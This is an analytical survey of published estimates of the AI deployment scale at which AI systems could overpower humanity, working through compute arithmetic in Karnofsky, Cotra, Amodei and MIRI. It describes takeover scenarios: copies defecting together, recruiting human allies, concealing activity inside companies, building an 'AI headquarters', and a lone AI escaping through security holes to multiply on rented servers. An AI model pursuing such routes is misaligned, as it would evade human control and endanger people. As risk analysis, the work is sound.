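# Published estimates of the AI deployment scale at which humanity could be overpowered

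## What it means to state a scale at which AI could overpower humanity

AI risk researchers have argued for years over whether AI systems could overpower humanity, meaning that they could kill, subdue or contain people against their resistance. A few writers have also tried to identify a deployment threshold, the scale of AI use at which AI systems acting together could do this. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on the blog Cold Takes by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, starts from several hundred million copies of a human-level system. *What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), gives no number and places the danger at the point where society could no longer recover if its automated systems failed together.

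Karnofsky gives a number of AIs and Christiano describes a condition of society, so the sizes of their thresholds can't be compared directly. Both derived their thresholds from assumptions about computing, economics and conflict, not from measurement, and they had somewhat different disasters in mind. Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from its vocabulary.

### Copies, computing and workers

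A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers. Loading that file onto suitable hardware and starting it creates one copy, a single running instance that can hold a conversation or work through a task. A company can make more copies from the same file, without repeating the training, until it runs out of hardware.

Computing is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measure an amount of computing, and FLOP per second measure a rate. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps statistics on AI, counts models by the FLOP used to train them, and puts 10^23 FLOP (a one followed by 23 zeros) well below today's frontier.

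The number of copies can be so large because training a model takes far more FLOP than running one copy of it, and the machines that did the training can run copies afterwards. If training used F FLOP and one copy needs r FLOP per second, the same amount of computation will run F / (r × t) copies for t seconds. With round figures chosen only for illustration, 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^15 FLOP per second for each copy, that is roughly 30,000 copies for a year (about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds). If the training run were a thousand times larger and each copy still needed the same FLOP per second, there would be 30 million.

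The weakest part of this calculation is r, the computing power needed to run one copy. *Counting AGIs*, an online essay on the problem, estimates it by several methods, including the ratio of training compute to running compute, the computing power of a human brain and the capabilities of chips. r can also change with how people use the model. If the best systems have to compute at length before each answer, each copy needs more computing power and the same hardware runs fewer copies.

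An AI copy may think faster than a person, or make mistakes no person would, so authors often convert copies into human-equivalent workers. One human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI work that matches one skilled person working at normal speed. The conversion includes a speed factor, which is how many times faster than a person a copy thinks or works. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a detailed fictional scenario of the next few years, a leading company can run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. That is as much thinking as 50 million people would do in the same time.

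Estimates of how many people an AI deployment is equivalent to can differ by a factor of hundreds, depending on the conversion used. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 model was producing about 19 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make that output equivalent to 80 million people. They then used tests by the evaluation organisation METR to count the tokens GPT-5 needed to finish software tasks of known length, which gave between 2.4 million and 24 million people. Blending the two approaches gave a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Older estimates divide a company's computing by what a human brain is thought to need, which yields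 only about 100,000.

Denain and colleagues also warned against reading their figure as 7 million jobs about to disappear, because it covers only tasks that AI could already do. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* series, argued that even with millions of automated researchers, progress might stall because the work is hard to divide, coordinate and recombine. So 100 million human-equivalent workers might not achieve together what their individual output would suggest, and a threshold in this unit means little unless its author says which conversion it uses.

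The remaining term is defection, which means AI systems acting against the people who run them, as when a trading program empties its owner's account. In correlated defection, many AI systems defect at about the same time, either by agreement or from a shared cause. For example, copies of one model have the same flaws, so a situation that makes one copy defect may make the rest defect too, even if they never communicate. Thresholds are nearly always about correlated defection. If a hundred million copies each defected at a different time, they would do terrible harm, but people would still have the other copies to help them respond.

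### What the thresholds count

Authors state their thresholds in four quantities. Headcount is the number of AI copies or human-equivalent workers. Share of work is the fraction that AI does of some kind of labour, such as all paid work or only AI research. Degree of dependence is how badly society would fare if its AI stopped working or turned against it. Physical capacity covers the robots, factories and weapons that AI can direct.

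The same number of AI workers can be a tiny share of the world's workforce and a large majority in one field. Seven million digital workers would be about 0.14% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at about 5 billion. If all 7 million did AI research, they would outnumber the human staff of the leading AI laboratories 700 to one, since Epoch AI estimates that those laboratories employ around 10,000 people in all. An author who thinks control of AI research is decisive will therefore worry about a number of AI workers that is very small relative to the wider economy.

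A country can depend heavily on AI even when the number of copies and their share of the work are tiny. If a few thousand copies balance the national power grid and nobody remembers how to do it by hand, the country cannot do without them. Physical capacity can also be low when the number of copies is huge. A billion copies confined to servers could design a weapon, but they would have to hire, persuade or threaten people to build it. Karnofsky thinks they could manage that. Someone who doubts it will want to count robots rather than copies.

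### Sufficient, necessary and depicted scales

Authors also differ in what they claim about the scale they name. A scale is sufficient if AI systems in that number or position could overpower humanity by defecting together, and necessary if they could not do it with less. Scenario writers make neither claim. They pick a number because their story reaches it by a certain date, and the story doesn't show whether half as many systems would have failed.

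Karnofsky argues that several hundred million AI copies would be enough to overpower humanity, but he sets no lower limit. In an appendix to the same post, he describes how a single AI that broke into enough servers might make a few copies of itself, recruit human allies and multiply from there. So even if OpenAI could field 7 million digital workers in 2025, the gap between that number and several hundred million would not show that the world had a wide margin of safety. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the digital workers can do some tasks, whereas Karnofsky's copies can do nearly anything a person could do at a computer.

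Claims of necessity are rarer because they require ruling out every less demanding route. They are easiest to make about physical capacity. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposed as a milestone an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks this is close, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, believes it may never happen. If AI systems killed everyone before reaching that point, their power supply could fail with nobody to repair it. Self-sufficiency therefore seems necessary for AI systems to outlast humanity, but not to overpower it, since they could keep people alive and working.

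### Three outcomes, often under one name

Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, which is the sense of "overpower" used above. He excludes subtle manipulation. Loss of control is broader and means that humans can no longer change what AI systems do, whether or not anybody has used force. Erosion of influence is a still more gradual outcome in which human wishes count for less and less in how companies, markets and governments run, perhaps without a single breaking point.

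Writers on AI policy use "loss of control" for various combinations of these. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines it as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, and includes cases where people cede control passively. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, looked for an agreed definition and found none. For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open the possibility that people regain control, while the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report suggests there is no clear way back. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their own taxonomy because of its uncertain nature, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes it as an accidental form of loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026),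 in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, discuss loss of control and risks to human autonomy separately, and consider it highly speculative that individual losses of autonomy could add up to a society-wide effect.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) departs furthest from Karnofsky's sense. On its account, people can lose control of a system without any AI gaining it, for example when a police force replaces its existing ways of identifying people with a biased facial recognition system. That kind of loss of control has no obvious minimum number of AI copies.

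Two people who agree about everything could seem to disagree because they are answering different questions. One might write that AI would need 300 million copies, and the other that 10 million would be enough. Both may be right if the first means the number AI would need to win a war against humanity and the second means the number at which governments could no longer switch AI off without wrecking their economies.

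Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes human influence draining away in one part and a sudden, unrecoverable breakdown in the other. Dylan Matthews, writing in Vox, presented it as a story of human irrelevance and societal collapse. In the comments on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that the wording led readers to think no robot armies would seize control of the world, when in fact AI systems would end up holding military power that humanity could not resist. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about the end state, and said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by "influence". He had focused on the earlier stage because he thought it was the last at which anyone could still act. The two men were describing the same course of events, but a threshold for the earlier stage would be lower than one for the later stage.

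### The assumption of hostility

Most of this work assumes that AI systems turn on humanity and asks whether they would succeed. Karnofsky explicitly asks readers to suppose that, for some odd reason, people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and he postpones the question of why that would happen. The chance that AI overpowers humanity at a given scale is the chance that AI systems attempt it together, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Deployment thresholds concern only the chance of success. Even if present deployment were far beyond a correct threshold, the danger would still be small if AI systems were very unlikely to make the attempt.

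Whether AI systems would try to overpower humanity is studied separately, with its own evidence. The *Singapore Consensus* distinguishes AI systems' capabilities to undermine human control from their propensities, meaning how often and why they use those capabilities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) focuses on evidence about power-seeking AI. Christiano sees reason to expect trouble because a system that wants influence would do well in training as a way of getting it, but he writes that he does not know how often training would produce such systems. The question doesn't apply to the erosion of human influence, which can happen without hostile AI.

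Karnofsky argues for asking whether AIs could succeed before asking whether they would try, because very few things could end civilisation if they tried, and any that could deserve worry before anyone has worked out their motives. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Richard Ngo raised a difficulty for this kind of reasoning. He argued that society may already be unable to recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but that this does not make such a thing likely, because the leaders have no strong way to coordinate or to bind one another afterwards. Another commenter, Wei Dai, thought coordination mattered less than Ngo supposed, since many military commanders seized power for themselves during China's warlord era without any especially strong agreement to do so. In his view, today's leaders hold back because most of them cannot see what they would do after a coup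 that would be better than using the power they already have.

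## Karnofsky's argument from hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky's Cold Takes post assumes that AI systems attack together, and argues that even systems of ordinary human ability could win because there would be so many of them. When he wrote it, the standard explanation for how AI could win was superior intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined a system that improves itself until it can hack software all over the world, manipulate people and design cheap weapons that defeat any army. Karnofsky takes that possibility seriously, but he wanted a case that would hold even if AI never became much cleverer than people.

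Karnofsky maintained this view a year later, in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2023) published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*. He told the host, Rob Wiblin, that nobody knows quite what a "superintelligent" system could do, and that a sceptic can set the idea aside without weakening the case for extreme concern. Wiblin thought it was a shame that so few people had made the argument from numbers, and partly blamed himself. He also disclosed that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic.

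### What the argument assumes

Karnofsky supposes that the decisive AI arrives around 2036 as a single system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. It has no body, but it can do whatever a human could do working remotely from a computer. He adds that each copy might have the skills of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders.

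The argument depends heavily on this premise. A system that could do nine-tenths of remote work would not meet it, and 300 million copies of that system might all fail at the same remaining tenth. Human workers differ, so a task that one cannot do is often easy for another.

He also assumes that training the system costs far more than running it, just as Microsoft Windows was expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to run on one more computer. The computers used for training can then run copies of the system. These copies earn money to buy or rent more hardware, and do research that lets the same hardware run more copies. Finally, he assumes that AI systems everywhere coordinate, including the ones people are relying on for help. This condition matters even more in Christiano's argument.

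### From a training run to a population

Karnofsky sets F, the FLOP used in training, at 10^30 and r, the FLOP per second that one copy needs, at 10^14. Dividing F by r gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or 317 million years, which he rounds to 300 million. Whoever built the system could run several hundred million copies for a year each.

He notes that this many copies would be over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and something like 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. If anything, these comparisons understate the amount of work involved, because a copy can run all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. If the copies think at human speed, 317 million of them would work as many hours as about 1.4 billion full-time employees.

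The same amount of computation could also run 3.8 billion copies for a month or 32 million for a decade. The number that can run continuously depends on how long the training took. If the computers took a year to train the system, they can run 317 million copies for as long as the machines last. If they took four months, they must be three times as fast, so they can run about 950 million.

Both inputs are guesses, so the table gives the number of copies that could run for a year under different values of each.

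| FLOP used in training | 10^13 FLOP per second for each copy | 10^14 FLOP per second for each copy | 10^15 FLOP per second for each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |
| 10^30 | 3.2 billion | 320 million | 32 million |
| 10^31 | 32 billion | 3.2 billion | 320 million |

If each input could be ten times too high or too low, the population could fall anywhere in a ten-thousandfold range, from the staff of a few large companies to four times the number of people alive. If both inputs are off by the same factor in the same direction, the errors cancel.

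In practice, the FLOP needed to train a model and to run it probably do increase together. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, developers get the most from their computing when they increase a model's size and its training data in the same proportion. The FLOP needed to train the model then grow with the square of its size, while the FLOP needed to run it grow in direct proportion to its size. A training run 100 times larger yields a model that needs 10 times as many FLOP to run, so the computers used for training can run 10 times as many copies. The population still grows with the size of the training run, but more slowly than the table suggests.

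When the post came out, one reader asked whether the computers would be free after training, since a developer that rented its hardware might spend 99% of its budget on training and have almost nothing left. The reply was that a company able to raise the money for a speculative training run could probably raise as much again once the system worked, and that falling prices would soon let someone afford twice the necessary resources. This seems right, and on Karnofsky's figures even the remaining 1% would run about 3 million copies for a year.

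Another reader raised a stronger objection. Running a model today takes relatively little computing because the model has stopped learning by the time people use it. If a human-level system had to keep training to do its work, each copy would need far more computing, and the estimate of 300 million copies would shrink. Karnofsky's argument assumes that a copy can do a job without further training.

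### The inputs in Cotra's report

Karnofsky took his inputs from Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which estimates how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used six biological "anchors", including the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, the computation that all of evolution did, and three estimates that start from a neural network about as powerful as the brain.

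Karnofsky assumes that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second, which he describes as about a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. It is a tenth of her central estimate for the brain, 10^15, but a hundredth of her central estimate for the AI system, 10^16. The AI estimate is higher because she added a factor of ten to allow for how unsophisticated the network designs of 2020 seemed. Better designs might remove that factor by 2036, but his footnote doesn't mention it. If he had used a tenth of 10^16, his calculation would have given 32 million copies.

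The brain figure is itself a judgement. In a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed, and warned that neuroscientists have no consensus.

Karnofsky's 10^30 FLOP for training is about ten times the compute available in 2036 in Cotra's central forecast. It is also near the low end of what she thought necessary, at about the 30th percentile for the least demanding of her three neural-network anchors. His scenario therefore assumes that developers have more compute than she expected and need less, as early arrival requires. The larger compute budget looks more plausible now than it did then. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reported a later critic's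 finding that Cotra had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute.

Karnofsky says that Cotra's central values would produce an even larger population. The reason is in her formula for training. In the notation used here it is

F = r × H × D

where H is the "effective horizon" in seconds and D is the number of such horizons the system must experience while it learns. D rises with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The effective horizon, as Epoch AI explains in its guide to the report, is the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. For predicting the next word it might be a second. For running a company it might be years.

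Dividing both sides by r gives F / r = H × D. The left side is the running time that the training computers can supply, and the right side is the amount of experience the system needed to learn. So, on Cotra's assumptions, the developer can run 300 million copies for a year because machines learn so slowly that training took the equivalent of 300 million years of practice.

Of Cotra's uncertainties, the length of the horizon matters most for the number of copies. A system that takes less computing to run also takes less to train, so the two effects largely cancel out. A longer horizon increases the computing needed for training but not for running, so every extra second means more copies. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She expected horizons of a few minutes at most to be enough for much useful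 work, such as answering customer service calls. But a system able to transform the world might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations and that took years to show whether they worked.

The number of copies depends heavily on the horizon, H. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander summarises Cotra's training requirement as H × 10^30 FLOP, with H in seconds. At her central estimate of 10^16 FLOP per second to run one copy, each second of horizon adds enough training compute to run about 3 million copies for a year. A horizon of 100 seconds gives Karnofsky's 300 million copies, and a horizon of a year gives 100 trillion.

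CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, lists the three neural-network anchors as roughly 10^32, 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP. If each copy uses 10^16 FLOP per second, these are enough to run 320 million, 32 billion and 32 trillion copies for a year. Karnofsky is therefore right that the middle of Cotra's range gives far more copies than he claimed. But her report also allows a median as low as 10^31 FLOP for the shortest horizons, which would give only 32 million.

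Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of copies would be far too high if human-level AI took much less computation to train. One of Cotra's anchors supposes that an AI could learn from about as much experience as a growing child, and CeSIA gives her median estimate for it as 10^28 FLOP. At 10^16 FLOP per second for each copy, the training computers could then run about 32,000 copies for a year. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5%, and if it were correct, other people would already own much larger computers that could also run the system. Still, the first company to have human-level AI would be in a very different position with 32,000 new workers than with 300 million.

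In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an AXRP podcast interview, Cotra said that her model's estimate of training computation spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Karnofsky accepts that kind of uncertainty. He calls her report a bounding exercise and says he reads it as a forecast of one system trained in one enormous run only to keep the example simple. His calculation supports the claim that the first human-level AI could quickly be very numerous, but it gives no more support to "several hundred million" copies than to 30 million or 30 billion.

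### From 300 million to billions

Karnofsky calculates an initial population of several hundred million copies, but the population he treats as sufficient to threaten humanity is, strictly, in the billions. He writes that we have "a civilization-level problem" if AIs with human-like skills seek to disempower us and their population is "in the same ballpark as (or larger than) that of all humans". There were about 7.9 billion humans when he wrote, 25 times the initial number of copies. The gap shrinks to a little under fourfold if one compares the copies' hours of work with those of the 5 billion people of working age.

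Karnofsky relies on growth to close the gap, and the copies could fund some of that growth by earning money. By his figures, a copy uses about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP a year. If a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, a copy costs about $3,200 a year to run, and one that earned $100,000 could pay for 30 more. Karnofsky thinks such reinvestment could quickly increase the population to billions, and that the AIs could end up with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

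At Cotra's central estimate of 10^16 FLOP per second, however, the same copy would cost about $320,000 a year and lose money until hardware became cheaper or software improved. Running 25 times as many copies would also take 25 times as much computing, and even with enough money, manufacturing the chips and supplying their power would take time. Wages would probably fall too if hundreds of millions of new workers all offered the same services.

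Research is the other source of growth, and it needs no new chips. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky said that AI developers could get the same performance with something like 15 to 18 times less computing than they had needed some years earlier, perhaps a decade. Human researchers achieved this mostly by thinking of ideas at their computers and trying them out. If AI could do their work, another improvement of the same size would increase 300 million copies to about 5 billion on the same machines.

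Karnofsky went further and described a loop in which AIs find a way to run twice as many AIs on the same hardware. If the doubled population can then double the efficiency again, "there's really no telling where that ends". But if each doubling of the population brings only half a doubling of efficiency, the first doubling leads to half a doubling, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total never exceeds two doublings. That is a fourfold increase, well short of 25-fold. Karnofsky credited the researcher Tom Davidson with the fuller analysis, said he was still thinking it over, and claimed only "at least a decent chance" of an explosive result.

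Karnofsky also drew on economic history. He argued that for most of the past, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more resources, and more resources fed more people, so growth kept accelerating. This loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when richer people stopped having more children, and growth settled at a few percent a year. He cited a report by David Roodman, written for Open Philanthropy, in which a simple extrapolation of the whole record has the economy reaching infinite size this century. Karnofsky argued that AI could restart the loop because anyone with money can turn it directly into more AIs. The extrapolation mainly shows that something must stop the trend before the economy becomes infinite, but Karnofsky's argument requires only 25-fold growth before that happens.

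He also named some possible bottlenecks. Some research has to wait for physical experiments, and some growth has to wait for people to build things. He expected these delays to slow some fields a lot and others only a little. Even software research needs computers for experiments, and the copies run on those same computers, so a company has to choose between running more copies and running more experiments.

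The speed of AI's growth matters to Karnofsky almost as much as its size. He told Wiblin he wouldn't be very worried if AI spent a decade slightly below human ability, another at about human ability and a third slightly above, because people could adapt as they went. He pictures months or years between systems near human level and systems that advance science very fast. He would presumably worry less about a few billion AI copies if they arrived slowly, because he thinks they could appear before anyone had learned to live with a few million.

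In their introduction to the interview, Wiblin and Harris use still larger numbers. They describe the world's computers running tens or hundreds of billions of human-level AIs, which would make machines the majority of the world's population, or at least have them do most of its thinking. Nobody in this exchange shows that hundreds of billions are necessary, or that 8 billion are enough. Karnofsky's phrase "same ballpark" expresses his intuition that an opponent with equal skills and numbers is dangerous. This seems reasonable, though small forces have often beaten larger ones, and large populations have often failed to throw off small ruling groups.

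### Bodies, plugs and warnings

Karnofsky argues that AIs could do harm without bodies by recruiting human allies, operating robots and military equipment remotely, and earning money to buy whatever else they needed. He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks most people would be worried, and so they should worry about the same number of AIs. The comparison is a good answer to the common objection that software can't hurt anybody without a physical presence, but unlike people on another planet, AIs run on servers that we can switch off.

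Karnofsky admits that if everyone realised what was happening, humans could drastically reduce the AIs' numbers by attacking or shutting down the few areas where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property under their control where they could run servers, do research and build equipment without interruption. He suggests in general terms that they might get one through people who act on their behalf, by concealing what they are doing inside the companies that run them, or through military equipment people have already handed them. Once established, a headquarters might be strong enough to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries, and its purpose might remain unclear for a long time.

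Karnofsky calls all this speculative and gives the routes as examples. His main point is that people shouldn't count on any one method, such as cutting the power, to stop a very large and capable opponent.

Karnofsky's own calculation weakens this reply, because the first 300 million copies exist only on the computers that trained them, which a single developer controls. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second could run ten copies at the compute he assumes for each, so all 300 million would need about 30 million such chips. Even a million copies would need 100,000 chips, along with the power supply and cooling of a large data centre. Karnofsky suggests that a huge population might fit into a relatively small space, possibly underground, but that would be possible only after large gains in efficiency. Hiding is therefore hardest just after the system arrives, when one company controls all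 the copies.

The base wouldn't have to hold every AI. In Karnofsky's main scenario, people have spread AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps including cars, robots and military drones. The AIs in ordinary data centres mostly behave well and wait for their chance. During an attack, people can shut down the ones they catch, but then they lose the use of those servers and machines. This answers the unplugging objection better than a secret headquarters does, but it makes the argument depend less on the number of copies and more on how much people rely on them.

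Like others, Karnofsky expects some warnings, such as individual AIs caught stealing, lying or exploiting security holes, but he doubts that a few scattered incidents would make the world give up AI. He compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which people start fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance to act together and win.

A reader of the post argued that humans could also go quickly from not fighting to fighting, and would have more reason to unite than the parties to a civil war, since an AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone. The reader made this point tentatively, because humanity has a poor record of cooperating on global problems. Still, the civil war comparison doesn't settle who would move first. Governments would have a much easier job if they reacted while there were still 300 million AI copies on one company's machines than if they waited until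 there were billions all over the world.

Karnofsky's reply to the idea that rival AIs would keep one another in check depends entirely on the assumption that they coordinate. In the interview, he said it is really unclear whether everyone would die even if AIs with their own values took over, because leaving people a nice life on Earth might take only a tiny share of the AIs' resources. The AIs would still have "defeated" humanity in his sense if they kept it contained.

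### When people run only a few AIs

In an appendix, Karnofsky considers a world that keeps the number of copies small by restricting human-level AI to a tiny portion of the available computing power. He thinks such a world might in many ways be more dangerous.

Karnofsky borrows Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The tinder is all the computing power that could run human-level AI but is being used for something else. The spark is a lone AI that breaks into a few servers and multiplies, earning money and renting more computers until its human allies are running an enormous number of AIs. From outside, the operation might look like a group of people renting servers for a trading business. The AI would face much less competition for server space in a world with few other AIs than in a world full of them.

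In this branch, the danger depends on how many copies an escaped AI could run, which is the computing power it could get divided by the FLOP per second each copy needs. The number of copies people have chosen to run hardly matters. If two countries each ran 1,000 copies but one had a thousand times as much rentable computing power, an escaped AI could grow a thousand times larger there. So this branch has no deployment threshold, and no number of copies would be safe by itself. Karnofsky thinks the danger comes from any AI that can find enough security holes to escape, and that the current state of cybersecurity makes this a big concern.

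An escaped AI would still have to grow from almost nothing while humans controlled every army, police force and bank, and it would have few other AIs to help it. The cost of a copy matters even more here than in the main argument. At $3,200 a year, each copy could easily earn enough to cover its own computing power and pay for more copies, so the growth Karnofsky describes could happen without further crime. At $320,000 a year, most copies would cost more than they earned, and the AI would have to keep stealing computing power in amounts that the owners would probably notice.

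## Estimates in which fewer but faster or more capable AIs are enough

Karnofsky's estimate was billions of copies because he assumed each was about as capable as a person. Writers who expect AIs to think much faster or better than people give smaller estimates. Comparing the number of copies alone can be misleading, because ten copies each thinking a hundred times faster than a person can do more work than a hundred copies at human speed.

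### Converting copies into workers

The usual way to compare a few fast AIs with many slow ones is to multiply:

human-equivalent workers = copies × speed factor × quality

Quality is how much a copy achieves with a given amount of thinking, compared with a skilled person. If a thousand copies think 20 times faster than people but waste half their effort on mistakes, they do the work of 1,000 × 20 × 0.5 = 10,000 people. A million copies that run at human speed but each get a hundredth as much done as a person also do the work of 10,000 people. The figures below don't account for the longer hours that a copy can work.

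An AI copy that thinks ten times faster needs about ten times as many FLOP per second, so a data centre that could run 300 million copies at human speed could run only about 30 million at ten times that speed. A small population of fast copies may therefore need as many chips as a large population of slow ones.

Multiplying the number of copies by their speed treats the two as interchangeable, which they often aren't. Speed matters much more than the number of copies when work can't be split up. If each step of a proof depends on the step before, one copy working at 100 times human speed finishes it in a hundredth of the time a human would take, while 100 copies at human speed would finish it little sooner than one.

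Speed doesn't help with waiting, though. Suppose a researcher spends a fifth of a project waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that thinks 100 times faster shrinks the other four-fifths to almost nothing, but it still has to wait, so it finishes only 4.8 times sooner. At 10,000 times human speed it finishes 5 times sooner. In general, if w is the share of the time spent waiting and s is the speed factor, the whole project goes faster by

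1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

which can never exceed 1/w. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Extra copies help only if they can run more experiments side by side, which takes laboratories and equipment. The same limit applies to building things, since concrete sets and ships cross oceans at the same speed however fast anyone thinks.

Quality is the least reliable of the three factors because it varies so much from task to task. No committee of chess players, however large, would beat the best chess program, so the program isn't equivalent to any number of players. If AIs had a similar advantage in war or politics, multiplying the three factors would badly understate their power.

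### Amodei's country of geniuses

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and Karnofsky's brother-in-law. He defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can do anything a person can do through a computer. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says computing clusters should be large enough to run that many copies by about 2027.

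Amodei calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a country of, say, 50 million people appears, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman.

He doesn't explain where the 50 million comes from. It may already include speed, since a million copies at 50 times human speed would give that number, as would 5 million copies at ten times human speed. But he then adds speed separately, writing that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people and that the country could take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. If the 50 million doesn't already include speed, thinking ten times faster would make it equivalent to 500 million workers. The table gives the results for several readings of his figures, with quality set at 1.

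| Copies | At 10 times human speed | At 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 million workers | 100 million workers |
| 5 million | 50 million workers | 500 million workers |
| 50 million | 500 million workers | 5 billion workers |

Amodei's figures imply between 10 million and 5 billion human-equivalent workers. Most of that range is far below the roughly 8 billion that Karnofsky meant by an AI population as large as humanity. For 500 million workers to match 8 billion, each would have to do the work of 16 ordinary people. That seems a modest requirement for Nobel-level scientists designing a new weapon, but far too much to expect of workers running a port.

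Amodei thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", militarily or through influence, if it chose to. It could divide its efforts among software, cyber operations, research on physical technology, relationship building and statecraft. He points out that people worried about Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union for the same reason, and argues that a much cleverer country would be more dangerous. But neither of them took over the world, although Germany had around 80 million people in 1939, the Soviet Union had more than twice as many, and both had land, factories and armies. The comparison supports Amodei's view only if the geniuses' ability makes up for their smaller numbers and their lack of these resources.

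Amodei considers the best counterargument to be that the geniuses have no bodies. He answers that they could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research, or build a fleet of robots. He also doubts that they would need a physical presence, since people often do things on behalf of others they have never met. Karnofsky gave much the same answer. It works better for influence than for manufacturing, because Amodei allows in his own definition that the physical world may limit how fast the AI can act. The geniuses' lead would therefore be greatest in software and persuasion and smallest in building robots, which take time to make however clever the designer is.

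Amodei also answers the objection that many AI systems would keep one another in check. He argues that developers use similar training methods, which may fail in the same way, and that most systems may derive from a handful of models. He thinks that even a small fraction of hostile copies might exploit technologies that favour attack over defence, so the rest couldn't always stop them. His argument implies that much less than his whole country could sometimes be enough. He doesn't say what fraction, but one per cent would be 500,000 copies.

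The AIs here make up for smaller numbers mainly through ability and secondarily through speed. Amodei argues that such ability is coming, citing a decade of steady improvement and engineers who now hand almost all their coding to AI. He offers much less support for the claim that such ability would be enough to win a conflict. He also does not think an attempt to overpower humanity is inevitable, or that theory alone makes one probable.

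### MIRI's small nation at ten thousand times human speed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than people, assumes much greater speed. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI suggests picturing artificial superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal human speed and make 200 years of scientific progress every week. MIRI means that a superintelligent AI would be at least this capable, and doesn't claim that a weaker AI would fail to overpower humanity.

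If everyone in a small nation such as Iceland, with about 400,000 people, were a scientist working at 10,000 times human speed, they would equal 4 billion ordinary workers, without counting their greater ability. At the computing power Karnofsky assumed for each copy, running that many AIs at that speed would take about 13 times as much hardware as his first 300 million copies. MIRI's scenario therefore involves fewer minds than Karnofsky's but, without big gains in efficiency, more hardware.

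MIRI supports the speed figure by noting that transistors switch millions to billions of times faster than the connections between brain cells. This shows that fast thinking is physically possible, but it is weak evidence of how fast an AI would think, because a model does a huge number of calculations to produce each word.

The main argument is that technology decides wars. According to MIRI, a superintelligence would beat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the 11th century. MIRI admits that developing technology takes testing, so thinking 10,000 times faster wouldn't make the whole process 10,000 times faster. But fast thinkers could use simulations so that they need few real tests, as designers of space probes do. They could also favour very small machines, which can build things and run experiments much more quickly than human-sized equipment.

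Even a little unavoidable waiting makes a large difference. With no waiting, the nation would gain a thousand years of progress in five weeks. If waiting took up 1% of the time that human scientists need, the same progress would take ten years, and if it took up 10%, a century. A much smaller lead might still win a war, and ten years of progress every year would still be frightening. But the simulations MIRI relies on work well for space probes because people measured the relevant physics long ago. In fields where the basic measurements are missing, researchers would have to make them first.

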